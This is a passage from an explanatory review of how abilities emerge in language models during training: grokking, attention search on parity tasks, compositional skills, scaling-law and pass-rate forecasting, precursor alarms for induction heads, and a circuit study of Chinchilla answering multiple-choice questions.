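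The patching made the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, and Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads using the same prompt they used to measure the effect. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times in training. Their comparison of several copying prompts includes only 410-million-parameter runs that solved every prompt, and it covers only seven of the ten runs. In those seven, the important heads for two prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but most of the heads differed.

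### Why some attention patterns are hard to find

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task that has one. The model reads 16 random bits and has to write 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of three input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The positions of the three bits for each output stay fixed throughout training, and the model has to learn them.

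Partial progress on parity does not improve accuracy. A model that has found two of the three bits is still right only half the time, because the third bit can reverse the answer. In a one-layer transformer, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps, one for each output bit. During one step, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly suddenly concentrated it on the right input bits.

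The researchers then added a bias that directed attention to the right bits from the start, and the models learned almost immediately. Calculating the parity was therefore easy, and finding the bits was the obstacle. The number of possible choices for one output bit gives an idea of the difficulty:

| Input bits | Sets of 3 bits | Sets of half the bits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 70 | Learned for sets of every size |
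| 16 | 560 | 12,870 | Learned with sets of 3, almost no progress with sets of 8 |
| 32 | 4,960 | 601 million | No progress with sets of 3 |

Attending to one bit or to all of them is easiest, since there are few such patterns to choose from.

A longer context can make even a simple pattern hard to find. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the model had to infer which of 256 rules applied. Models took longer to start improving when the rows were longer, and with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the right cells, models started improving after about 100 steps at every length.

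Models with more attention heads did better on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches independently, so having more heads makes finding the pattern more likely. This could explain why larger Pythia models acquire abilities sooner, but it is uncertain whether the toy results apply to language, because the toy patterns depend on fixed positions, while an induction head has to find its target by content. The Pythia experiments also cover only simple abilities in models below 1 billion parameters.

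The training data also affects the search. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies a task in which a model must find one relevant token in a long sequence, and reports that it helps to repeat the relevant token within the sequence or to repeat some of the information across many training examples.

### Progress behind a flat score

A score can also stay flat while the mechanism is forming. This happens in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The main model quickly got these right but did badly on the others until about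 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a whole number k. The score is highest when c is the right answer, but a single value of k doesn't separate it clearly from the others. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score 1.4.

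Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing the five corresponding frequencies from the network's output, which destroyed its performance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. They then went back through training and measured the loss when the output kept only the five frequencies, and the loss on training examples when the output lacked them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses both stayed flat, but the loss with only the five frequencies began to fall and the loss without them rose, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with rotation. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, while the network was discarding the rest of the memorised solution. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training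 rule that keeps shrinking all the parameters and so favours the solution with smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks did not grok.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a later account of grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Experiments confirmed two further effects that this account predicted.

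Grokking is a poor model of emergence in language models in one respect, which Baherwani and colleagues point out. In grokking, performance on new examples improves late, after the training loss is already low, whereas in abrupt learning the training loss itself drops. Grokking does show that a model can make internal progress while its score stays flat. Nanda and colleagues could measure that progress only because they already knew the finished mechanism, and their measures did not predict when the jump would come, which limits their use for forecasting.

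### Tasks that combine several skills

A task can also improve suddenly because it needs several skills at once, each of which improves smoothly. If it needs k skills and a model applies each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, then

success ≈ q^k

This is the same formula as for exact match on long answers, with skills in place of tokens, so smooth gains in q can again look like a jump. But partial credit may not smooth this curve, because a single output token may depend on all k skills.

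*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) proposed this explanation after experiments with diffusion models, which generate images. The models trained on some combinations of shape, colour and size and then had to draw others. The ability to draw new combinations appeared suddenly, and later for those that differed more from the training images. However, the researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities of the right shape, colour and size, so the metric is partly responsible for the multiplicative pattern.

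*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests the formula more directly in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers froze each model's parameters and taught it each skill by training 20 vectors placed before the input text. They trained the skills separately, then placed two sets of vectors before the same input. In one set of tasks, each skill edits a field in a record. The researchers included only pairs in which each skill worked at least 90% of the time alone, so the formula predicts a success rate of at least 81%. The average success rate was between 1% and 8%, depending on the model. When the model wrote out the result of the first edit and then applied the second in a separate call, the average was at least 99%.

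This experiment was an unusually hard case because its parts had never worked together. Skills that rearrange digits combined well with operations the models could already perform and that had appeared alongside those skills in training. One group of skills reached a median of 98% with the operations it was trained alongside. This fell to 13% when the researchers substituted separately trained vectors for the same operations, even though each substitute worked well alone. A high q for every part is therefore not enough, because the parts must also be compatible with each other.

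In ordinary pre-training, a model can also learn the parts of a skill long before it can combine them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*From Copying to Composition*, 2026) gave models prompts that define word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", show three of the four combinations of size and number, and ask for the fourth. A model can either combine the two definitions or wrongly copy the most similar example. OLMo-2-7B could recover each ending hundreds of billions of tokens before it could combine them. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, the requested meaning began to influence its answer more than the misleading example did. Its accuracy on multiple-choice versions rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the correct form without options at about 3.6 trillion.

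In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar order across nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models mostly learned tasks that chain simple operations, such as forming "running" from "run" and then capitalising it, after they had learned the individual operations. This fits the idea that complex tasks depend on simpler skills. However, the delay in OLMo-2-7B suggests that q^k can greatly overestimate success when a model has not yet learned to combine those skills.

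### Tasks that need many steps in sequence

A model can have too few layers to learn a skill, however long it trains. A transformer passes the activations for each token through its layers once, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. If a task requires l steps that each depend on the previous one, the number of layers needed may grow in proportion to l. Wei and colleagues suggested this in 2022 as one reason an ability might need a minimum model size, since larger models usually have more layers. Induction heads are a small example, because an ordinary transformer needs two layers to form them.

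The number of layers a network needs doesn't always grow as fast as the number of steps in the task. To add eight numbers, a network can first add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, and finally add the last two, which takes three rounds instead of seven successive additions. Extra layers can also make the search harder. In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, models with one layer reliably solved the parity task, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 training steps. But deeper models did better on the task with rows of cells and many possible rules, which requires several stages of computation.

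Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. Each written result becomes part of the model's input, so the model can use all its layers again for the next step. The model then needs only enough layers for the hardest single step, while the length of the written answer grows with l. This may be why writing out steps allowed a 40-million-parameter LaMDA model to add eight-digit numbers. The two-call results in *When Skills Fail to Compose* are consistent with this explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of depth, because in the second call the model also receives the intermediate result explicitly in a familiar form.

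### Distinguishing a failed search from a lack of capacity

Varying the seed is a good first step. If even one small model acquires the ability from the same data, models of that size have enough capacity, and the other runs must have failed for another reason. This happened with copying in the smaller Pythia models. Failure in every run is harder to interpret, because even ten seeds can easily miss a rare success.

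If longer training produces the skill, the model had enough capacity for it. A model without enough spare capacity does not improve with more training, as in the experiment by Gu and colleagues with invented biographies. A flat score never rules out later success, though, because a model that has not yet learned a mechanism for the skill may improve suddenly at any point. Researchers should therefore also track the probability of the right answer and, if the mechanism is known, measure how far it has developed inside the model. Making the skill more common in the training data is a less useful test because it can help in both cases. It can help a model learn a mechanism, and it can also lead a model with little capacity to use some of it for the skill.

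The most direct way to test whether a model lacks only one component is to patch that component in. If the model then succeeds, it already had the other parts it needed. Baherwani and colleagues were able to take the component from a later checkpoint of the same run, but a run that never acquires the ability has no such checkpoint, and an attention head in one run need not have a counterpart in another. Researchers may instead be able to bias attention towards a known pattern or change the architecture, as in the parity and one-layer experiments. If this fails, the model may lack capacity or some other component.

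Removing a competing mechanism does not give a model the mechanism it lacks. Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model so that ten of its heads stopped attending to the misleading example, but it still couldn't write the correct form. Further training on synthetic documents that define endings and then require the model to supply them did produce the ability in models of the same family.

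A researcher who suspects that depth is the obstacle can ask the model to write out the intermediate steps. Success would show that the model can carry out the individual steps, but it would not show that depth was the obstacle, because writing the steps out also makes them easier to combine. Training models with different numbers of layers but similar parameter counts would test the effect of depth more directly.

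## Predicting an ability before the larger model is trained

Before training a large model, developers can measure only smaller ones, whose ordinary scores on an emergent ability are near zero. Forecasters therefore look for something else that already changes at small scale, such as the loss, the rate of very rare successes, the effect of fine-tuning, scores on easier benchmarks, or a component inside the model.

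### Predicting the loss, then the score

A common method is to train several small models on the data planned for the large one, then fit two formulas to the results. The first relates loss to training compute, and the second relates task score to loss. Forecasters use the first formula to predict the large model's loss from its planned compute, then use the second to predict its score from that loss.

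Suppose three small models trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP reach losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. The second drop is 0.7 times the first. If every later drop shrinks by the same factor, then after n tenfold increases from 10²⁰ FLOP

L = 1.70 + 0.7ⁿ

Suppose also that the three models answer 0.03%, 1.1% and 13% of the questions correctly. These scores lie on an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^((L − 2.04) / 0.08))

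The first pair of columns below gives the resulting forecast. The second pair uses the same accuracy curve and changes only the third model's loss, from 2.19 to 2.20.

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Loss after the change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.04 | 49% | 2.07 | 42% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.94 | 78% | 1.98 | 69% |

Changing one measurement by 0.01 moves the estimated floor of the loss from 1.70 to 1.80 and raises the estimated compute needed to get half the questions right by about 70%.

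Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same weakness in real fits. They estimated scaling laws from several independent samples, each with 128 training runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data but differed widely in their estimates of the floor, which makes up most of a forecast far from the data. When they compared two transformer designs, which one was predicted to perform better at large scale depended on whether they fitted a separate floor for each design or assumed a shared one.

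Predictions were much better over shorter extrapolations. Laws fitted on models of up to 34 million parameters predicted the loss at 268 million well, provided that the researchers had tuned the hyperparameters thoroughly. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. No scaling law was visible when the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings per model size. A rough law appeared with 64 combinations, and it was accurate only with 256.

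Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. A badly tuned small model has a higher loss than it should, which tilts the fitted curve. The extra runs take relatively little compute, since training one model with a billion parameters takes as much as training 1,024 models with 34 million, if data grows in proportion to model size.

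The second step is usually the weaker one. If every small model performs at chance, their scores can't be used to predict the loss at which performance will start to improve. On the four harder tests that Du and colleagues used, a forecaster with no model below a loss of about 2.2 would have had only a flat line to extend. One remedy is to train a small model for much longer, so that its last checkpoints reach the loss expected of the large model. This works for common skills, but Huang and colleagues found that larger models do better on rare skills at the same loss, so a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the large model's performance on those skills.

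The method also requires the training data to stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work in which models with equal loss had equal abilities, even when they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer, as long as they were trained on the same data. They say that changing the data breaks this link. They don't claim to predict abilities, but they suggest that a developer who only wants a better model can compare designs by loss at small scale. A design that reaches any given loss with less compute also reaches the associated abilities with less compute, whatever those abilities turn out to be. They cite an earlier finding that scores on as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

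### Drawing answers until one passes

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on any ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates with a procedure called PASSUNTIL. The model answers the same question again and again, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program checks each answer as it arrives. Sampling stops after r correct answers, where r is usually 1 or 2, or after a limit such as 100,000 attempts. If the model needed K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

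PU = r / K

Measuring a lower pass rate takes more compute. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, getting two successes takes about 20,000 answers to each question. If a model with 30 million parameters writes answers of 100 tokens, that is roughly 10¹⁴ operations per question, or a thousandth of the compute that Hu and colleagues' recipe uses to train a model of that size.

Hu and colleagues prove that r / K is the maximum likelihood estimate, but it is too high on average because a lucky early success raises it a lot. This bias matters at low rates: with r = 1 and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimate averages about 9 in 10,000. With r = 2, it averages about twice the true rate, and the formula (r − 1) / (K − 1) removes the bias. The bias with r = 1 is largest for the models that succeed least often, so it can make progress look slower than it is.

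To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues use essentially the same formula that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to exact match. For a model with N parameters, it is

PU ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are fitted constants. A plot of log(−log PU) against log N is then a straight line. For example, if a model passes 0.01% of the time and one four times as large passes 0.1%, each fourfold increase in size multiplies −log PU by 3/4. The next two models in the series should pass 0.6% and 2% of the time. On a test with 200 questions and one attempt each, the first two would probably both have scored zero.

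Hu and colleagues trained one series of models on code and another on code mixed with other text. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the pass rate of a model with 2.4 billion. The tests included HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Emoji Movie, which asks for the film that a row of emojis represents. One forecast used the average pass rate over a whole test. The other fitted each question separately, since pass rates on easy questions reach their ceiling while those on hard ones are still near zero. Where a question was too hard to give usable pass rates, they estimated the rates from the loss on a correct answer.

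| Task and training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row. On Emoji Movie, the forecast by question was 19% too high, which is still good for a rate that most tests could not detect. But the forecast did not have to extend far, because the largest model used for fitting had about 40% of the target model's compute, and the target model still failed most of the time. Hu and colleagues did not test the method at 10 billion parameters or more.

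The formula did not fit some tasks. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unnatural pattern from four examples. On five of them, performance improved faster with model size than the formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. A forecast fitted to the small models on these tasks would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

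Hu and colleagues prove that combining several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If success at each step follows the formula, the fast-improving steps drive early progress and the slowest step later holds it back, so progress should slow rather than accelerate. They suggest that a model may contain two circuits for the same task, with the better one determining the result. One circuit works best in small models but improves slowly with size, and the other overtakes it in larger models. A curve based on two circuits fitted the data better, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, and Hu and colleagues call their check of the hypothesis superficial. If they are right, even very precise measurements of small models won't reveal a circuit that is not yet the better of the two.

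### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

PASSUNTIL doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options already passes a quarter of the time, and small gains are hard to distinguish from random variation around that baseline. A researcher would need about 750,000 questions to tell a true accuracy of 25.1% from 25%. Repeated sampling on the same questions doesn't solve this, because a model's fixed bias toward certain options can also move its score slightly above or below 25% on a particular test.

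In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues identified a second difficulty. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong option 12%, so it answers incorrectly. A larger model gives the right option 30%, exactly as forecast. Its answer is correct if the most likely wrong option has 20%, but still wrong if that option has 35%.

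A model that has learned more about a subject often assigns higher probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, because they usually belong to the same subject and have the same form. Its accuracy may therefore improve or not, and a forecaster has to predict how the probability of each option will change on each question. Predicting the average change is not enough, since gains on questions the model already answers correctly don't raise its accuracy.

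Scoring starts with the log-probability of the right option, which tends to follow scale closely. The procedure then compares this option with a few others and records only whether it came first. Both steps discard information and weaken the relationship with compute, so a forecaster should fit the probabilities of the right and wrong options separately, then calculate accuracy from them.

Rewriting the questions so that the model must produce an answer removes the chance baseline and makes dense sampling possible, but it also changes the ability being tested. OLMo-2-7B, for example, could choose the right word ending long before it could write it.

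### Fine-tuning small models on the task

If small models show no usable signal even with many samples, a forecaster can fine-tune them on the task, as Snell and colleagues proposed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in smaller models, and the more data is used, the smaller those models can be. The forecaster repeats the fine-tuning with different amounts of data, records the model size at which the ability appears each time, and extrapolates to estimate how large a model must be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

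Suppose models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples rise above chance at 10²¹ FLOP of pre-training compute, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 2 × 10²¹, and those fine-tuned on 250 at 4 × 10²¹. The threshold doubles each time the number of examples falls to a quarter. This pattern can't continue to zero examples, where it would put the threshold at infinity, so the forecast depends on a formula for how the curve levels off. Small models can't test that part of the formula, because it describes models that need little or no fine-tuning.

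Snell and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases they could predict from smaller models whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without fine-tuning. That range is smaller than the thirteenfold gap in compute between the two largest GPT-3 models.

The method needs a training set for the task and many fine-tuning runs, although each run takes little compute compared with pre-training. It also assumes that fine-tuning speeds up what pre-training would eventually have done. A small model may instead learn a shortcut that works only on questions like those in the fine-tuning set. The forecast would then be too optimistic, because pre-training would not teach the larger model that shortcut.

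### Using models that already exist

Training a family of small models is expensive for an academic group, but a forecaster can sometimes use public models instead. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the benchmark scores of such models. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so a few combined measures of general ability capture most of the differences between models. Within each family, these measures rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The forecaster then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on the task of interest from the combined measures.

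Predicting task performance from general ability handles differences between model families better than a single plot against compute. Suppose two families each gain a point of general ability with every tenfold increase in compute, but the second scores a point higher at the same compute. The second family then reaches any given level with a tenth of the compute. A task that becomes solvable at a certain level of general ability will have a different compute threshold in each family but the same ability threshold in both.

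The forecaster only has to run the public models, but the forecast is affected by whatever those models have in common. For example, if developers trained many of them on practice questions for the benchmarks, the measurements will overstate their general ability. At least some of the models must also succeed at the target task, or there is no curve to fit. The method is therefore best suited to estimating when a different model family will reach an ability that some public models already have, and is poor at predicting abilities beyond those of the strongest public models.

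### Watching for a known precursor

Researchers who know how an ability works inside a model can watch for its parts during training. An induction head depends on an earlier head that records which token came before each position, so the earlier head should form first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the earlier head's formation predicts when a model will begin to copy repeated sequences.

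He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings and different seeds. He counted copying as present once it raised the probability of the right token about sevenfold on two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. An alarm went off when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a threshold. The runs fell in nearly the same order by alarm time as by copying time (rank correlation 0.977). The median alarm came 975 steps before copying, about 15% of the run.

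A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, because it detected the change only after the change had begun. A high correlation alone is therefore poor evidence that a signal can be used for forecasting.

Howe used half the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the interval contained the actual time in all 15 of the other runs. He then fixed the rule before applying it to new runs. The interval contained the actual time in all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

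The alarm also must not sound when the ability isn't going to appear. Howe trained models that could not acquire induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the alarm never sounded. He then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for another reason, and the alarm sounded in all 10 models that could not acquire induction. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same moment as the internal signal removed these false alarms, and the combined alarm gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the models that did learn to copy. Across all the experiments, the suitable version of the alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs where the ability could not develop. With so few runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

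The fixed interval failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the alarm and copying about 2.3 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to copying, with a median of 84%. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore mean copying at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. This version of the rule held in all 5 new runs at another learning rate, but nobody knows why the fraction should be constant.

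The evidence from published models is consistent but coarse. In the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, the previous-token head appeared before the models could copy. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had the head but could not yet copy. All five Pythia runs that Howe examined learned to copy at about the same token count, so they can't be used to test whether the method distinguishes between runs.

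Howe's single-author paper covers one simple ability in very small models. Its method also can't replace a forecast made before training, because the warning comes after most of the training needed for the ability. For induction, earlier work by Aoyama and Wilcox uses the batch size, the context length and statistics of the data to predict in advance when the ability will form. That prediction is the same for every seed, and the precursor adds information about how the timing differs between seeds.

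Knowing the mechanism was essential. In separate experiments on grokking, Howe tried a statistical signal that didn't require knowing the mechanism, and it at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms on new runs, and he concluded that it had mostly been detecting his own changes to the training procedure.

### Matching the method to the ability

For a named ability with a test, the choice of prediction method depends largely on the answer format. If the model writes its answer and a program can check it, dense sampling is the best start, because it measures the ability itself and needs few assumptions before the extrapolation. For multiple-choice tests, a forecaster can predict the option probabilities from loss or use public models that already pass. Fine-tuning is worthwhile when small models show no sign of the ability and training examples are available.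 With any of these methods, it helps to train one model of intermediate size and check the forecast against it, which may reveal a wrong floor or a second circuit before the expensive run begins.

For an ability with a known mechanism, a developer can also record the precursor throughout the large run, as a warning that the ability may be about to form. The developer needs to calibrate this warning on smaller runs with the same training recipe, including some in which the ability can't form. Outside researchers usually get only a few checkpoints after training has finished, which is enough to study the order of events but not to give a warning.

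If nobody has thought to test for an ability, forecasters have no score to extrapolate and no mechanism to watch. They can use only general measures such as loss, and OpenAI's experience shows that forecasters can learn little from these about particular abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should publish the loss of their base models and use it in shared safety standards. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of its own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

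Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Based on that one surprise, he expects further major abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know which and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

Even the date when a developer will reach such a range is hard to predict. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. Budgets and methods both change over time, so the break in this trend doesn't refute scaling laws fitted to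 a single recipe. According to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the break.

A steady loss doesn't rule out new abilities either. On OpenAI's measure, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although they are almost three years apart. thezvi infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, which a base model's loss can't reflect.

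## Choosing a model that has the ability and can be examined

Training a large model is expensive, but copying its parameters costs almost nothing. If developers published everything from their training runs, outsiders could study an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to acquire without repeating the training. In practice, few organisations can pay for such a run, and they decide what to release. When an ability needs this much compute, outside researchers may therefore be unable to download the parameters or checkpoints, and they can't afford to train the model again themselves.

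A developer can remove the limits on access to a model's parameters and checkpoints by publishing them, but each repeat of the training run takes the full amount of compute again. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released the Olmicro family of small models in November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* reports that pre-training the smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Training the largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on 16 such machines. On a single machine, ten runs with different seeds would take ten days at the smallest size and about three years at the largest. One run with GPT-3's compute would take nearly four times as long as one run of the largest Olmicro model.

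### What access each question needs

| Question | Access needed | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the ability? | Permission to send it prompts | Multiplication and addition in GPT-3 |
| Which components produce the ability? | The final parameters | Removing induction heads |
| When did it form, and from what data? | Checkpoints and training data | Word endings in OLMo-2-7B |
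| Does it form in every run? | Many runs that differ only in seed | Copying in Pythia |

Researchers can compare model sizes or count rare successes just by sending prompts. Continuous metrics such as the Brier score also require the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, which not every service provides. A service may also offer only the post-trained model, so outsiders cannot test whether the model already had the ability after pre-training.

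With the parameters, a researcher can record activations, patch them and remove components. These experiments can explain how the finished model performs a task, but not how it learned to. Studying the learning requires checkpoints saved during training and the training data, since a skill may appear late only because it is rarely needed to predict the text. Training data is available less often than checkpoints. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

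Public sets of repeated runs exist only for small models. Besides the Pythia runs, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes ten GPT-2 models from Stanford, five with 124 million parameters and five with about 350 million, each trained from a different seed.

### How Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies to trace an emergent ability inside a large model. It examines how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer on MMLU. All seven researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which had trained the model.

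They first checked whether a smaller model would do. They scored three sizes in two ways, by the letter of the answer and by its text:

| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but couldn't match them to their letters. To confirm this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches the fragment "concent". Again only the largest model beat chance. The smaller models' loss was what a model gets by dividing its probability equally among A, B, C and D, so they had learned to reply with a letter but not how to choose the right one. Loss is continuous, so the grading rule did not create this jump. The researchers think the ability needed a large model because multiple-choice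 questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard for a network to learn.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads, and each layer also has a block of neurons called an MLP. A transformer's final score for each token is, apart from a scaling factor, the sum of what all the heads and MLPs contribute. The researchers could therefore calculate for each component

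net contribution = amount added to the correct letter − average amount added to A, B, C and D

For example, a head that adds 2.0 to the correct letter and 0.4 to each of the other three adds 0.8 on average, so its net contribution is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The researchers averaged each component's net contribution over 128 questions from six subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well. Just 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the positive contributions.

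Activation patching confirmed that these 45 components matter. When the researchers copied the components' activations from one question into a run on another question with a different answer, the model mostly gave the first question's letter. When they patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect than expected. Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this, but later parts of the model may compensate for the change.

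The heads fell into four groups, with no sharp boundaries between them:

- Correct-letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one particular letter, whichever answer is right.
- Amplification heads come late in the network and seem to strengthen a choice that earlier components have made.

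The researchers worked backwards from the correct-letter heads and found other heads that attend to the text of the right answer. These pass information to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it to find the matching letter. This was surprising because the model could have copied each letter onto the answer text that follows it and looked it up there, much as an induction head does. The study doesn't explain how Chinchilla works out which answer is right, and parts of the proposed circuit remain a hypothesis.

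Lieberum and colleagues then asked what the correct-letter heads search for. They could compress the signals that a head compares to just three numbers without any loss of performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these numbers represent a position in a list, such as "second item", which should work with any labels. To test this, they changed the prompts:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
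| Other punctuation between the options, or no opening sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels | The compressed signal recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The heads therefore appear to use both list position and something specific to the letters A to D. An explanation that fit the original questions almost perfectly was only partly right, which the researchers discovered only by varying the labels.

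The study shows that standard methods can find the last steps of a circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters. They worked less well at identifying what information those steps use. The task also made the analysis easier, because picking a letter is a simple procedure that the researchers could separate from knowledge. The researchers describe the work as very labour-intensive and leave open whether other models pick letters in the same way.

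### Models available at the end of 2026

Outsiders can now attempt a similar study with K2, because its developers released its checkpoints, data and code. LLM360's *K2* reports that the model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is close to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and the same number of tokens. The table compares K2 with other model families that have public checkpoints. The OLMo 2 token count comes from Ai2's *OLMo 2*.

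| Family | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND for the largest (FLOP) | Released besides final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124 and about 350 million | 0.21 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | Five seeds per size, checkpoints for the smaller size |
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | Checkpoints, data, ten seeds at sizes up to 410 million |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion | 8.5 × 10²² | 1,707 checkpoints in all, data, code |
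| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Checkpoints, data, code |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Checkpoints, data, code |

Pythia is the most convenient model family for comparing random seeds, but it lacks many abilities. Ai2 notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU. Training that model took about as much compute as training the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which also scored around chance.

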